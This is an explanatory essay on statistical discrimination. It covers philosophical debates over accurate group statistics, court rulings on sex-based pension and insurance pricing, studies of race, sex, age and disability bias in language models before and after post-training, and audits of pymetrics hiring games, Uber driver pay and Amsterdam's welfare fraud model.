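Critics of moral encroachment object that the harm a mistaken belief would cause is not evidence about whether the belief is true. The risk of ruining an innocent person is a good reason not to make an accusation, but it doesn't change the odds that the accused is guilty. On this view, rules about action can address all the moral concerns.

### Whether reason and morality can conflict

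Tamar Gendler, a philosopher at Yale, thinks people can face a conflict between reasoning well and treating others well. *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) opens with the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at a Washington club in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men at such a club may well have been staff, so her assumption may have rested on an accurate generalisation.

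Gendler argued in 2011 that people who live in a society divided by race, and who reject those divisions, must either neglect evidence by not absorbing facts about which groups do which jobs, or absorb those facts and work to suppress the associations that follow. Part of her evidence was research in which some white people did worse on a concentration task after talking to a Black person, apparently because self-control had tired them. That explanation is now weaker, because a 2016 replication by more than 20 laboratories found little sign that using self-control reduces it soon afterwards.

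Several philosophers deny that there is a dilemma. Alex Madva argues that people can know a stereotype without it coming to mind when it is irrelevant. Katherine Puddifoot points out that stereotypes also distort what people notice and remember, so resisting them often improves accuracy. Georgi Gardiner argues that group statistics alone seldom support an outright belief about one person. In Franklin's case there was better evidence, because all the club's attendants wore uniforms and he did not.

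The conflict is mild for an insurer, because its actuaries can know how often young men crash even if the company declines to use the figure. The company gives up money and some accuracy in its prices, but nobody has to believe anything false. Narayanan proposes the same approach for language models, which is to leave their associations intact and control how systems use them.

### Forbidden base rates

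Gendler also drew on experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Philip Tetlock, Orie Kristel and colleagues. The paper uses the term "forbidden base rates" for accurate group statistics that people feel they must not use.

In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an executive deciding where to sell home insurance. Fire or break-ins damaged 10% of houses each year in three towns, and less than 1% in three others. Some students also read that the risky towns were 85% Black and the safe ones 85% white. Others read nothing about race, and a group added later read that the risky towns were 85% white. A questionnaire had sorted the students into racial liberals, moderates and conservatives.

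The students rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they agreed that the executive should charge the same price everywhere. Liberals averaged 6.6 when the risky towns were Black, 4.8 when race was not mentioned and 4.5 when the risky towns were white. They were more likely than other students to say that the company should not use the statistics even if they were true, but no more likely to dispute them or to argue that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run.

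A second experiment asked 330 people to set a price themselves. They played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio, where the yearly risk of fire was 1 in 1,000, 1 in 500 or 1 in 100, depending on the neighbourhood. To make a fair profit, the company needed to charge $100, $200 or $1,000 in these areas, or $430 if it charged everyone the same. After quoting a price to a homeowner in the riskiest area, some participants learned that its population was 70% Black, compared with 10% in the safest area, and were told they could change their quote.

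Of those participants, 27 of 52 liberals lowered the price, as did 9 of 40 moderates and 2 of 48 conservatives. Liberals cut it by an average of $190 and everyone else by $22. Eleven people raised it, nine of them conservatives. Liberals who learned about the racial pattern also became more eager to attend Black cultural events and a rally for racial equality, which Tetlock and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to cleanse themselves morally.

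These results show that many people object to some accurate statistics for moral reasons, but not that they are right to do so. A homeowner with a fireproof house is misjudged in the same way whether the neighbours are Black or white, so a concern for treating people as individuals would apply equally in both cases. The liberals' concern depended on which group paid. This fits Hellman's and Lippert-Rasmussen's accounts better, although nearly half of the liberals still kept their price or raised it.

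### Women's pensions in Los Angeles

Courts have decided this question in cases where nobody disputed the generalisation. Women live longer than men on average, so their pensions cost more. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power therefore made female employees contribute 14.84% more from their wages than male employees, for the same monthly pension.

In *Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that charging women more than men for their pensions was sex discrimination. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that women live longer on average, but the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination against "any individual", and many women die younger than the average man. Those women took home less pay because of their sex and would never receive the extra years of pension that were supposed to make up for it. Stevens wrote that "even a true generalization about the class"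 was not a good enough reason to treat them that way.

The department replied that men would then subsidise women. Stevens answered that people who cost less to insure always subsidise those who cost more. Unmarried workers help to pay for married workers' pensions, and heavy drinkers may help to pay for the pensions of workers who drink less, who tend to live longer. He wrote that only habit makes one subsidy seem less fair than another. The department had also applied its own principle inconsistently, since it charged men and women equally for death benefits, which are worth less to people who live longer.

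Stevens also observed that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy by race. In 1973 a white baby in the United States could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. Anyone who accepts the department's argument for pricing by sex must explain why it would not also justify pricing by race. The efficiency defence by itself provides no reason to treat the two differently, but Hellman's view and the harm-based view do.

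The ruling was narrow in practice. An employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let them buy pensions on the open market, where women might get less. The court also refused to order refunds, because refunds could have ruined pension funds whose managers had acted in good faith. Five years later, in *Arizona v. Norris*, the court also ruled against plans that paid women smaller pensions for equal contributions. Education Week (1983) printed the opinion.

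### Insurance prices in Europe

A European directive of 2004 barred insurers from using sex to set premiums, but it let member states exempt insurers who had accurate data showing that sex was a determining factor in risk. A Belgian consumer group, Test-Achats, and two men who paid more than women for life insurance challenged the exemption. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exemption, effective 21 December 2012.

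The court's reasoning was mostly about consistency. The directive was based on the assumption that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance, and its purpose was to treat them equally. The court found that an exemption with no end date worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It did not examine whether pricing by sex would be wrong if lawmakers had started from a different assumption.

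Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union, had gone further, arguing that insurers used sex as a substitute for things that affect risk more directly, such as work, diet, smoking and driving habits, because sex is easier to record. She said that convenience could not justify this. She compared it with basing medical insurance premiums on skin colour because the risk of skin cancer varies with it, which she thought would plainly be unacceptable even if the figures were right.

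Kokott regarded age differently, because everybody passes through each age. Young men pay a surcharge partly for their age and partly for their sex. A man who pays more at 20 because he is young will pay less at 40, as will everyone else who lives that long, but nothing within car insurance offsets the extra he pays because he is male.

### The bill for equal prices

Economists reply that a ban doesn't remove the risk, so somebody else has to pay for it. At a single price of £750, each young woman in the example pays £250 towards young men's accidents. If 20 of the 100 women decide driving is no longer worth it, the insurer must collect £140,000 from 180 people, and the price rises to about £778. More women may then leave. Stevens found no sign of this in Los Angeles, because an employee who wanted to leave the pension plan would also have had to leave the job. Such departures are a more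 serious risk where customers can easily go without insurance.

Schanze cites a German newspaper's account of prices in January 2013, headlined "More expensive for all". The newspaper reported that people whom the old prices had disadvantaged gained little, while some lower-risk people faced steep increases. That was only three weeks after the change, and insurers may have raised prices as a precaution while they learned who would buy. Schanze's other evidence comes largely from forecasts by the consultancy Oxera, including one for the Association of British Insurers, which had an interest in the result.

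The difficulty raised in the forecasts is still real. Women tend to drive less powerful cars, so pricing by engine size keeps part of the old price difference between the sexes. Insurers might also use medical details, personality tests or devices that track how people drive. They could then judge individuals more accurately, as Kokott wanted, but those individuals would have less privacy.

A survey by the University of St. Gallen in five European countries suggests that customers object less than the court did. They accepted sex as a pricing factor, most readily in car insurance, although sex and age were the least popular factors. Schanze also notes that the claimants in *Test-Achats* were men, whereas discrimination law developed to protect groups that had suffered prejudice. Hellman's view would support distinguishing men from such groups, but Kokott's argument applies equally to both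 sexes.

### What facts could settle

Some of this disagreement is about how well sex predicts risk once an insurer knows more. Suppose young men crash twice as often as young women only because they drive twice as far. Charging by the mile would then predict claims just as well as charging by sex, and the efficiency defence would no longer support a surcharge on men. Eidelson's and Kokott's objections would no longer apply either, because each driver would pay for their own driving. The disagreement would remain if men still crashed more often per mile than women with the same cars and similar records.

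Researchers could also measure how many low-risk customers leave when prices are equal, and how much the people who lose under each policy can afford to lose. Those figures matter a great deal to anyone who judges by efficiency or harm. It would also be useful to know whether the treatment helps to cause the difference between groups, as in Coate and Loury's model, where people train less because employers expect them not to have trained. If it does, the accuracy of the generalisation is a poor excuse for continuing the treatment.

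No measurement would settle whether an insurer treats a new driver unfairly when it knows only his age and sex. The price is accurate for his group and the insurer has overlooked nothing, but he may be one of the 90 who will not crash. Burger's argument implies that he has no complaint, while Stevens's reasoning, applied outside employment, implies that he does, because he would have paid less if he had been a woman.

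## Whether language models get their biases from public text or from later training

With most AI systems, it is hard to tell whether a bias came from public data or from developers' choices, because nobody can examine the system with only one of them in place. Researchers can come closer to this with language models, because some developers publish both the version pretrained on a mass of text and the version that has also been post-trained. Researchers can give both versions the same job applications. If the pretrained version already rates disabled applicants lower, the bias probably came from the text. If only the post-trained version does, the bias more likely came from post-training.

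Developers choose the text for pretraining and the public can influence post-training, so comparing a model before and after post-training does not fully separate the public's biases from the developers'. A bigger problem is that post-training changes much more than how a model treats groups. A pretrained model is built to continue a document, and when researchers make it choose between two CVs, it may choose almost at random and so appear unbiased. Post-training teaches the model to do the task, which may bring out associations it had already learned from text. A bias that grows during post-training may therefore still have come from the public.

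### Hiring decisions before and after post-training

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. They adapted the correspondence test, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in signals of group membership and compare the responses. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The CVs varied in education, experience and skills, and each stated the candidate's sex and race and whether they reported a disability. The models included ten pairs of pretrained and post-trained versions.

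In those pairs, post-training raised the advantage of female candidates by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and it worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The percentages are large because the starting effects were tiny. The study measured each effect, *b*, on a logarithmic scale. A candidate's chance of beating an otherwise identical rival from the comparison group is:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*b*))

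An effect of zero gives each candidate a 50% chance. The table converts the results for the ten pairs.

| Candidate and rival | Effect before | Effect after | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Woman against man | +0.0255 | +0.1263 | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| Black against white | +0.0187 | +0.0960 | 50.5% | 52.4% |
| Disabled against non-disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0871 | 49.1% | 47.8% |

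In 1,000 contests between equally qualified men and women, the woman would win about 506 before post-training and 532 after it.

The pretrained models already had biases in the same directions, which did not always match those of human employers. Wang and colleagues compared the models with a review of 169 correspondence tests on people. In those tests, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants received 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. Women received 4% more than men. The models' small preference for Black candidates, even before post-training, is evidence against the simplest version of the data view, in which a model repeats employers' discrimination. Public text could still be the source, because people also write a great deal against discrimination.

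### Stronger bias or less random choices

Post-training also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications (education, experience, grades and skills) by between 235% and 352%. The pretrained versions had barely distinguished between good and bad CVs, so their biases may have been small partly because they chose so randomly.

As a rough calculation, suppose a pretrained model tossed a coin three times out of four and otherwise chose exactly as its post-trained version does. It would pick the woman 50.8% of the time, the Black candidate 50.6% and the disabled candidate 49.5%. The real pretrained models' figures were 50.6%, 50.5% and 49.1%. Post-training could therefore have produced most of the growth in the biases toward the woman and the Black candidate just by making the choices less random.

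The results are similar when the biases are measured against the weight given to education. Before post-training, being a woman helped a candidate as much as 1.2 extra years of education, and afterwards as much as 1.3 years. For Black candidates, the figure rose from 0.9 years to 1.0. The disability penalty fell from the equivalent of 1.6 years to 0.9, although disabled candidates lost more jobs to it in absolute terms after post-training. Post-training clearly changed who got hired, but these figures are weak evidence that it created the underlying preferences.

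Some patterns changed in ways that less randomness would not easily explain. After post-training, women's advantage was larger in better-paid occupations, a trend barely visible before. The models also treated missing information differently. When a CV had no work experience section, the advantages of women and Black candidates shrank by nearly half, and the disability penalty almost doubled. This resembles Phelps's employer, who relies more on group averages when he has less information about the applicant. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the models' inferences about the groups are accurate.

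The researchers examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, to explain why disability fared worst. Olmo 3 was the only model family in the study with fully open training data. They used other language models to sort 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behaviour, and found that disability appeared in 4.6% of them, gender in 5.8% and race in 5.1%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

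They also measured how far changing one candidate's stated group, and nothing else in the CV, moved the model's internal calculations towards choosing that candidate. By the final step of these calculations, post-training had shifted the effect of being a woman or Black in the candidate's favour, and the effect of being disabled slightly against them.

The explanation is plausible and, if correct, would trace the disability result to designers not including enough examples about disability. But nobody has retrained Olmo 3 with more of these examples to see whether the penalty shrinks. A shortage of them also cannot explain why pretrained models already penalised disabled candidates.

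### Older applicants and the case of Olmo 3

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared both versions of ten models, each from a different developer, across 76 occupations, most of which require a degree. Each model read short profiles of two applicants and chose one to interview. The researchers gave one applicant a name typical of Black or white men or women, and a graduation year that implied an age either under 35 or over 45. They repeated each choice 20 times, reversing the order of the applicants half the time.

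On average, post-training raised the selection rate of Black applicants by 1.5 percentage points relative to white applicants, and of women by 1.1 points relative to men. A few models accounted for much of this. Before post-training, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4 selected applicants with Black names 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than those with white names. Afterwards, Gemma 3 selected them 0.2 points less often and Granite 4 selected them 1.0 point more often. Without these two models, the average shift on race was close to zero. The average shift on gender fell to 0.5 points without Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose gap in favor of women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points.

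The shift against older applicants was more consistent. It occurred in eight of the ten models, and the average penalty grew from 2.1 to 5.7 points. Granite 4 went from no measurable age bias to a penalty of 10 points. The two exceptions, Falcon H1 and Qwen 3.5, shifted slightly in older applicants' favour.

Less random choices after post-training could also explain part of this. Granite 4's pretrained version took almost no account of whether an applicant's skills matched the job, so its choices may have been too random to reveal an age bias. But it did penalise Black names, so random-looking choices do not always hide a bias. GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, is better evidence that post-training added to the age bias. Its pretrained version already responded strongly to skills. Post-training raised the weight on skills by about a third but roughly doubled the age penalty, from 6 to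 13 points.

Bone and colleagues could follow the change in Olmo 3 through post-training because its developer publishes copies of the model from each stage. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. The second uses pairs of answers, one better than the other, and the third rewards the model for correct answers that software can check. The age penalty rose from 5.1 to 10.1 points during supervised fine-tuning, then fell slightly to 9.4 and 9.3 after the next two stages. The model's ability to choose qualified applicants also improved most during supervised fine-tuning.

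A developer who skipped that stage to avoid the age bias would therefore get a model much less useful for recruiting. By the end of post-training, the age penalty and the weight on matching skills had both grown by about 80%, so Olmo 3 may have learned to act more firmly on both. However, the penalty grew faster than the weight on skills during supervised fine-tuning itself, so it is worth examining whether the examples used at that stage taught the model something about age or only how to compare applicants.

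### Applicants whom nearly every model rejects

Post-training also made the models agree with each other more, which matters if many employers use them. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. This happened to 5.6% of applicants with the pretrained models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones. If ten employers each decided by tossing a coin, about 1% of applicants would be rejected by at least nine of them.

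Most of the increase came from agreement about matters other than race, sex and age, probably including qualifications. An applicant whom nine competent recruiters reject may be a poor match for the job. But the models' demographic biases also became more alike. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and age, the rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, compared with 2.9% to 8.3% before post-training.

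The overall exclusion rate depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When the post-trained models scored applicants one at a time from 1 to 10, 47% to 55% of each group met the study's definition of exclusion. Older applicants again did worse, so the age difference is more convincing than the exact rate.

### Swapping the post-training data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) describes an experiment that points back to pretraining. It studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. A model shows anchoring if it recommends a larger budget share after someone first asks whether the share should be more than 74%.

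The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had used different post-training data. They trained each model on its own post-training data and on the other's, three times each with different random starting points. They scored every version on 32 biases, including stereotyping and favouritism towards one's own group. If the post-training data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining caused them, the scores should depend on the pretrained model.

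Pretraining explained the pattern better than post-training did. The researchers grouped the models in three ways and scored each grouping on a scale where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping ones. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by post-training data scored 0.028, and random grouping scored 0.014. All three scores are low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The researchers found the same order with versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had post-trained.

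In a result that bears directly on the hiring studies, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a test of whether they accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50. After the swap, most versions were still biased in the same direction as their original model, so pretraining had apparently left a tendency that appeared only once the models had learned to answer questions. Comparing either model only before and after its original post-training would have suggested instead that the post-training data created the bias.

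The study is limited as a guide to discrimination because most of the 32 biases have nothing to do with social groups, and stereotyping could behave differently from the overall pattern. OLMo and T5 also differ in their internal design, so the result reflects everything about the original model, not only the text it was trained on. Itzhak and colleagues used a cheaper training method and cut one of the two datasets from 15 million examples to 350,000 to save money. More extensive post-training might have changed the models' biases more.

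### Prejudice that post-training leaves in place

Post-training can also remove a bias from the answers that developers check while leaving it elsewhere. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked what the writers were like. Many of the texts came in pairs with the same meaning, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".

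The models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the researchers said that a defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

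To measure the effect of post-training, the researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on people's judgements of its answers. They rated the adjectives each model associated with Black people on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When they asked about Black people openly, the average rating rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When dialect was the only sign of race, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that chance could explain.

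Hofmann and colleagues trace the prejudice to web text, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect. Developers know about open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but common datasets of human judgements contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If this is right, the prejudice came from the public and developers failed to notice it. However, the comparison covers only one model and its successor, and OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

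A model can also pass direct tests for bias and still make stereotyped associations. Bai, Wang and colleagues showed this for eight post-trained models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), which appeared in a journal as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). GPT-4 correctly recognized 98% of the time when a BBQ question lacked the information needed to answer it. But when asked to write "black" or "white" beside each word in a list, it put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones.

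That result exaggerates the problem, because the colour words have meanings unrelated to race. The associations were weaker with African names but persisted. Bai and colleagues also had the models write profiles of a Black and a white candidate and then match them to jobs as an executive and a secretary. GPT-4 tended to give the Black candidate the secretary's job. Across all eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested appeared in such decisions, though less strongly than in the word lists.

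Because the study included no pretrained versions, it cannot show where the associations came from. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared models before and after post-training and found more bias in word associations afterwards. When a word such as "black" was ambiguous, they found little sign of race in the early stages of the post-trained models' processing. They suggest that the training against racism therefore fails to take effect. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested how 77 models completed sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the pretrained models favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but those from only some of the post-trained models did. Post-training seems to have reduced this favouritism in some models, but increased the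 bias in word associations that Sun and colleagues measured.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement may come from how the studies indicate an applicant's group. Wang and colleagues stated race explicitly and found that nearly every post-trained model favoured Black candidates. Bone and colleagues used names and found little consistent change on race, while Hofmann and colleagues used dialect and found strong prejudice. These results would fit if post-training teaches models to respond to explicit mentions of race but has less effect on subtler signals. However, no study has compared all three signals in the same models on the same task.

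The choice of models matters too. Wang and colleagues needed models with published pretrained versions, so their ten pairs came from only three families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Olmo. Five of the pairs were Qwen models, which may share much of their training. Bone and colleagues took one pair from each of ten developers, so their average depends less on any one company's methods. Only Wang and colleagues tested disability, and only Bone and colleagues tested age, so neither team directly tested the other's clearest findings.

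The same model can produce opposite findings when asked different questions. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models CVs that differed only in name or pronouns. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men, but most recommended lower pay for women. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to score freelancers one at a time and found that sex and ethnicity had little effect on the average score. However, the model weighted credentials differently for different groups, which an average can hide.

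Tests with invented applicants can also miss disparities among real ones. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names from about 10,000 real applications and still found racial gaps. GPT-4o passed 76.6% of Asian applicants, 68.5% of white applicants and 65.9% of Black applicants. The gaps could come from proxies for race or from differences in the applicants' experience. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells a competing hiring model, so their comparison should be treated with some caution. Because all these hiring tests treat each decision separately, they would not detect the biases that Wu and colleagues saw form over a series of hires.

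### An experiment that could separate the causes

The most useful next step would be to post-train one pretrained model several times, changing one thing about the data each time. One version could use the ordinary data, a second could leave out every example that mentions race, sex, age or disability, and a third could add examples about the equal treatment of disabled people. Researchers would have to repeat each training run several times, because Itzhak and colleagues found that random differences between runs could make a clear bias almost disappear.

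If the second version chose qualified applicants well and still favoured women, the preference would have come mostly from pretraining, and post-training would only have revealed it. If the preference disappeared, the examples about social groups would be the likelier source. If the third version penalised disabled applicants less than the first, that would support Wang and colleagues' explanation. The researchers should give each version the same applications, some stating the applicant's group and others only suggesting it through a name or dialect. They should also report each bias relative to the weight on qualifications, so that a more decisive model does not automatically look more prejudiced.

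Olmo 3 would suit this experiment because its pretrained version and post-training data are public. A full test would also need a second pretrained model, trained on different text but otherwise identical. If the age penalty were 10 points after one post-training and 2 after another, regardless of the pretraining text, post-training would be the cause. If the penalty instead changed only with the pretraining text, pretraining would be the cause. If it appeared only with one combination of text and post-training, it would depend on both. Itzhak and colleagues considered this design but judged it too expensive because it requires pretraining the same model more than once.

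## Tracing the source in systems already in use

Unlike some developers of language models, companies and governments rarely publish the systems they use to decide on jobs, pay or benefits. Outsiders may learn who was accepted or refused, but they seldom see the label the system was trained to predict, the training data or the other models the developers considered. They can therefore measure a disparity more easily than they can explain it.

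To trace a disparity to its source, an investigator changes the label, the training data or the objective, keeps everything else the same, and measures the disparity again. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they retrained a hospital model to predict illness instead of cost. Few people have had the access needed to do this with a system in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment system using five years of its decisions, notes that independent evaluations of such systems are rare.

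### Job applicants judged by online games

Pymetrics sells software that screens job applicants by how they play 12 or 16 short online games, one of which measures risk tolerance by having them pop balloons. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company gave them the data and could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

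For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in pymetrics' database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues think employers were very likely to reject the rest, because a typical position drew too many applications to read them all.

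The label was therefore whether somebody already had the job, not whether they did it well. Suppose 60% of white players and 40% of Black players are cautious with the balloons, and caution makes no difference to the work. If 90% of the firm's employees are white and 10% are Black, 58% of them will play cautiously. If the comparison group is half white and half Black, 50% of that group will. The model will learn to score cautious applicants higher, which helps white applicants even though race is not one of its inputs.

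Pymetrics knew of this danger and tried to remove bias from each model. In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. The company's own published analysis found no disparity large enough to prompt legal scrutiny.

Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled all the positions. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people, 53.3% from Asian people and 58.3% from white people. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

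But US guidelines apply the rule to each job separately, and the result changed when the researchers did the same. They found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), and on Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). These figures include a correction for positions that would fail by chance when hundreds are tested. Without it, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

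The positions with adverse impact received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. Among applicants, 31% of Black people and 19% of Asian people applied for at least one such position. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, describes the 26% and 15% figures as shares of applicants rather than applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-recommended group for each of these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have advanced.

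Pooling can hide such gaps in two ways. First, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people apply for each of two jobs, one in a warehouse and one in finance. The software recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white ones for the warehouse job, but 40% and 60% for the finance job. The finance job fails the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.67, yet the pooled rate is 55% for both groups. Second, positions with large gaps can be outweighed by many positions with small ones. The second way probably explains more of the pymetrics result, because only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants.

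### What the hiring data cannot show

In an interview with Smith (2026), *Q&A*, Sarah Bana said the paper had "no causal evidence". She guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, a person at the poverty line may approach risk differently from someone who has never missed a meal. She also suspected that the employees whose play trained the models were not very diverse, but the data did not include those employees. Her co-author Dan Jurafsky said much the same in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, and added that nobody can fix a disparity without knowing its cause.

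All three sources could have contributed. Pymetrics chose to train its models on current employees, and those workforces may reflect past prejudice in hiring. If people who play its games like current employees do the job better, optimal hiring decisions may also conflict with fairness. The researchers had no records of job performance, which would help distinguish these sources. They also could not say whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that served employers as well.

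The figures have other limits. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the disparities could look different if they had. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the number of people affected, partly because they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants reported their race. Many applicants were outside the United States, so the four-fifths rule is a convenient benchmark but not always the relevant law.

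The study also found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions received no recommendation at all, which is more than independent decisions would produce. One reason may be that pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days. For comparison, the study reanalysed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US employers. The rejections in that experiment looked independent, but the economists had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so several employers may turn down the same unsuitable person without sharing any software.

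Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*, reports that Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment. But pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* tells applicants that an outside firm audits the software for bias every year, as New York City law requires. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers and appears to merge that data in its worked example. An audit that merges data in this way could miss the disparities they found.

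### A pay gap among Uber drivers

At Uber, investigators could see much more of how the disparity arose. Uber's software offers trips to drivers without considering their sex, but women still earned about 7% less per hour than men. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) studied more than a million US drivers and attributed the whole gap to differences in experience, location and driving speed. The team included current and former Uber employees.

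They used a method called Gelbach decomposition, which begins with the raw gap in earnings. The analyst then estimates how much each factor affects earnings when sex and all the other factors are in the same equation. Each factor's contribution to the gap is:

contribution = (men's average − women's average) × effect of one unit of the factor on earnings

The factors' contributions and any unexplained remainder add up to the raw gap. The order in which the factors enter the calculation does not matter because the analyst estimates all the effects together.

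Suppose men have completed 600 more trips than women on average, and every 100 trips raise hourly earnings by 0.5%. Experience then contributes 3 percentage points to the earnings gap. If men drive 2.5% faster, and each extra 1% of speed raises earnings by 0.8%, speed contributes 2 points. If men work in areas that pay 2% more, location contributes 2 points. Together these account for the whole 7-point gap, so the equation's estimate of the effect of sex itself is zero.

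The chapter *A broader view of discrimination*, in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, explains what contributed to the earnings gap between male and female Uber drivers. Men stayed with Uber longer and drove more hours a week, so they gained more experience, though women learned just as much from each trip. Women drove less often in more lucrative but less safe areas, almost entirely because they lived in safer areas and chose where to drive based on where they lived. Men also drove faster and so completed more trips. Riders who cancelled on female drivers did not contribute significantly to the gap.

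If riders had often cancelled on women, or if Uber had secretly favoured men with the same experience, location and speed, the analysis would probably have shown it. But the result does not establish that the gap is fair, because discrimination can affect those factors. For example, if a company paid everyone strictly by grade and never promoted women, grade would explain its entire pay gap.

*A broader view of discrimination* makes this objection to each of Uber's factors. Women left the platform much more often than men, and the study did not examine whether harassment by riders was a reason. Women may drive more slowly partly because riders would give an aggressive woman lower ratings than an aggressive man. If faster driving causes more accidents, Uber's software may also reward men for worse service. Women may avoid some lucrative areas because those areas are more dangerous for them.

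The chapter does not measure any of these possibilities. Someone with Uber's records could test the first by checking whether women who report harassment leave sooner than otherwise similar women who do not. An outsider could run a correspondence-style experiment that varied drivers' names, but it would show only how riders responded to the name, not how experience or a driver's neighbourhood affects earnings.

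People who disagree about what counts as discrimination can still use the decomposition, because it shows where a change would narrow the gap. The chapter suggests that Uber could make harassment easier to report, warn drivers who speed, and teach new drivers the strategies that others learn through experience. If easier reporting kept more women driving and the earnings gap then shrank, that would be better evidence about the cause than the decomposition.

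### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Amsterdam's attempt to find and correct a bias in its Smart Check software is unusually well documented publicly. The city wanted the software to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate for errors or fraud. It hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the project in MIT Technology Review, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published the analysis behind the article.

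Smart Check used 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. It drew on municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income and past claims, according to Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, and its designers knew that some inputs could act as proxies for these traits. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. It was trained to predict whether staff had found a past application worth investigating, a judgement that the city admitted was partly subjective. More than half of the training examples were labelled as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

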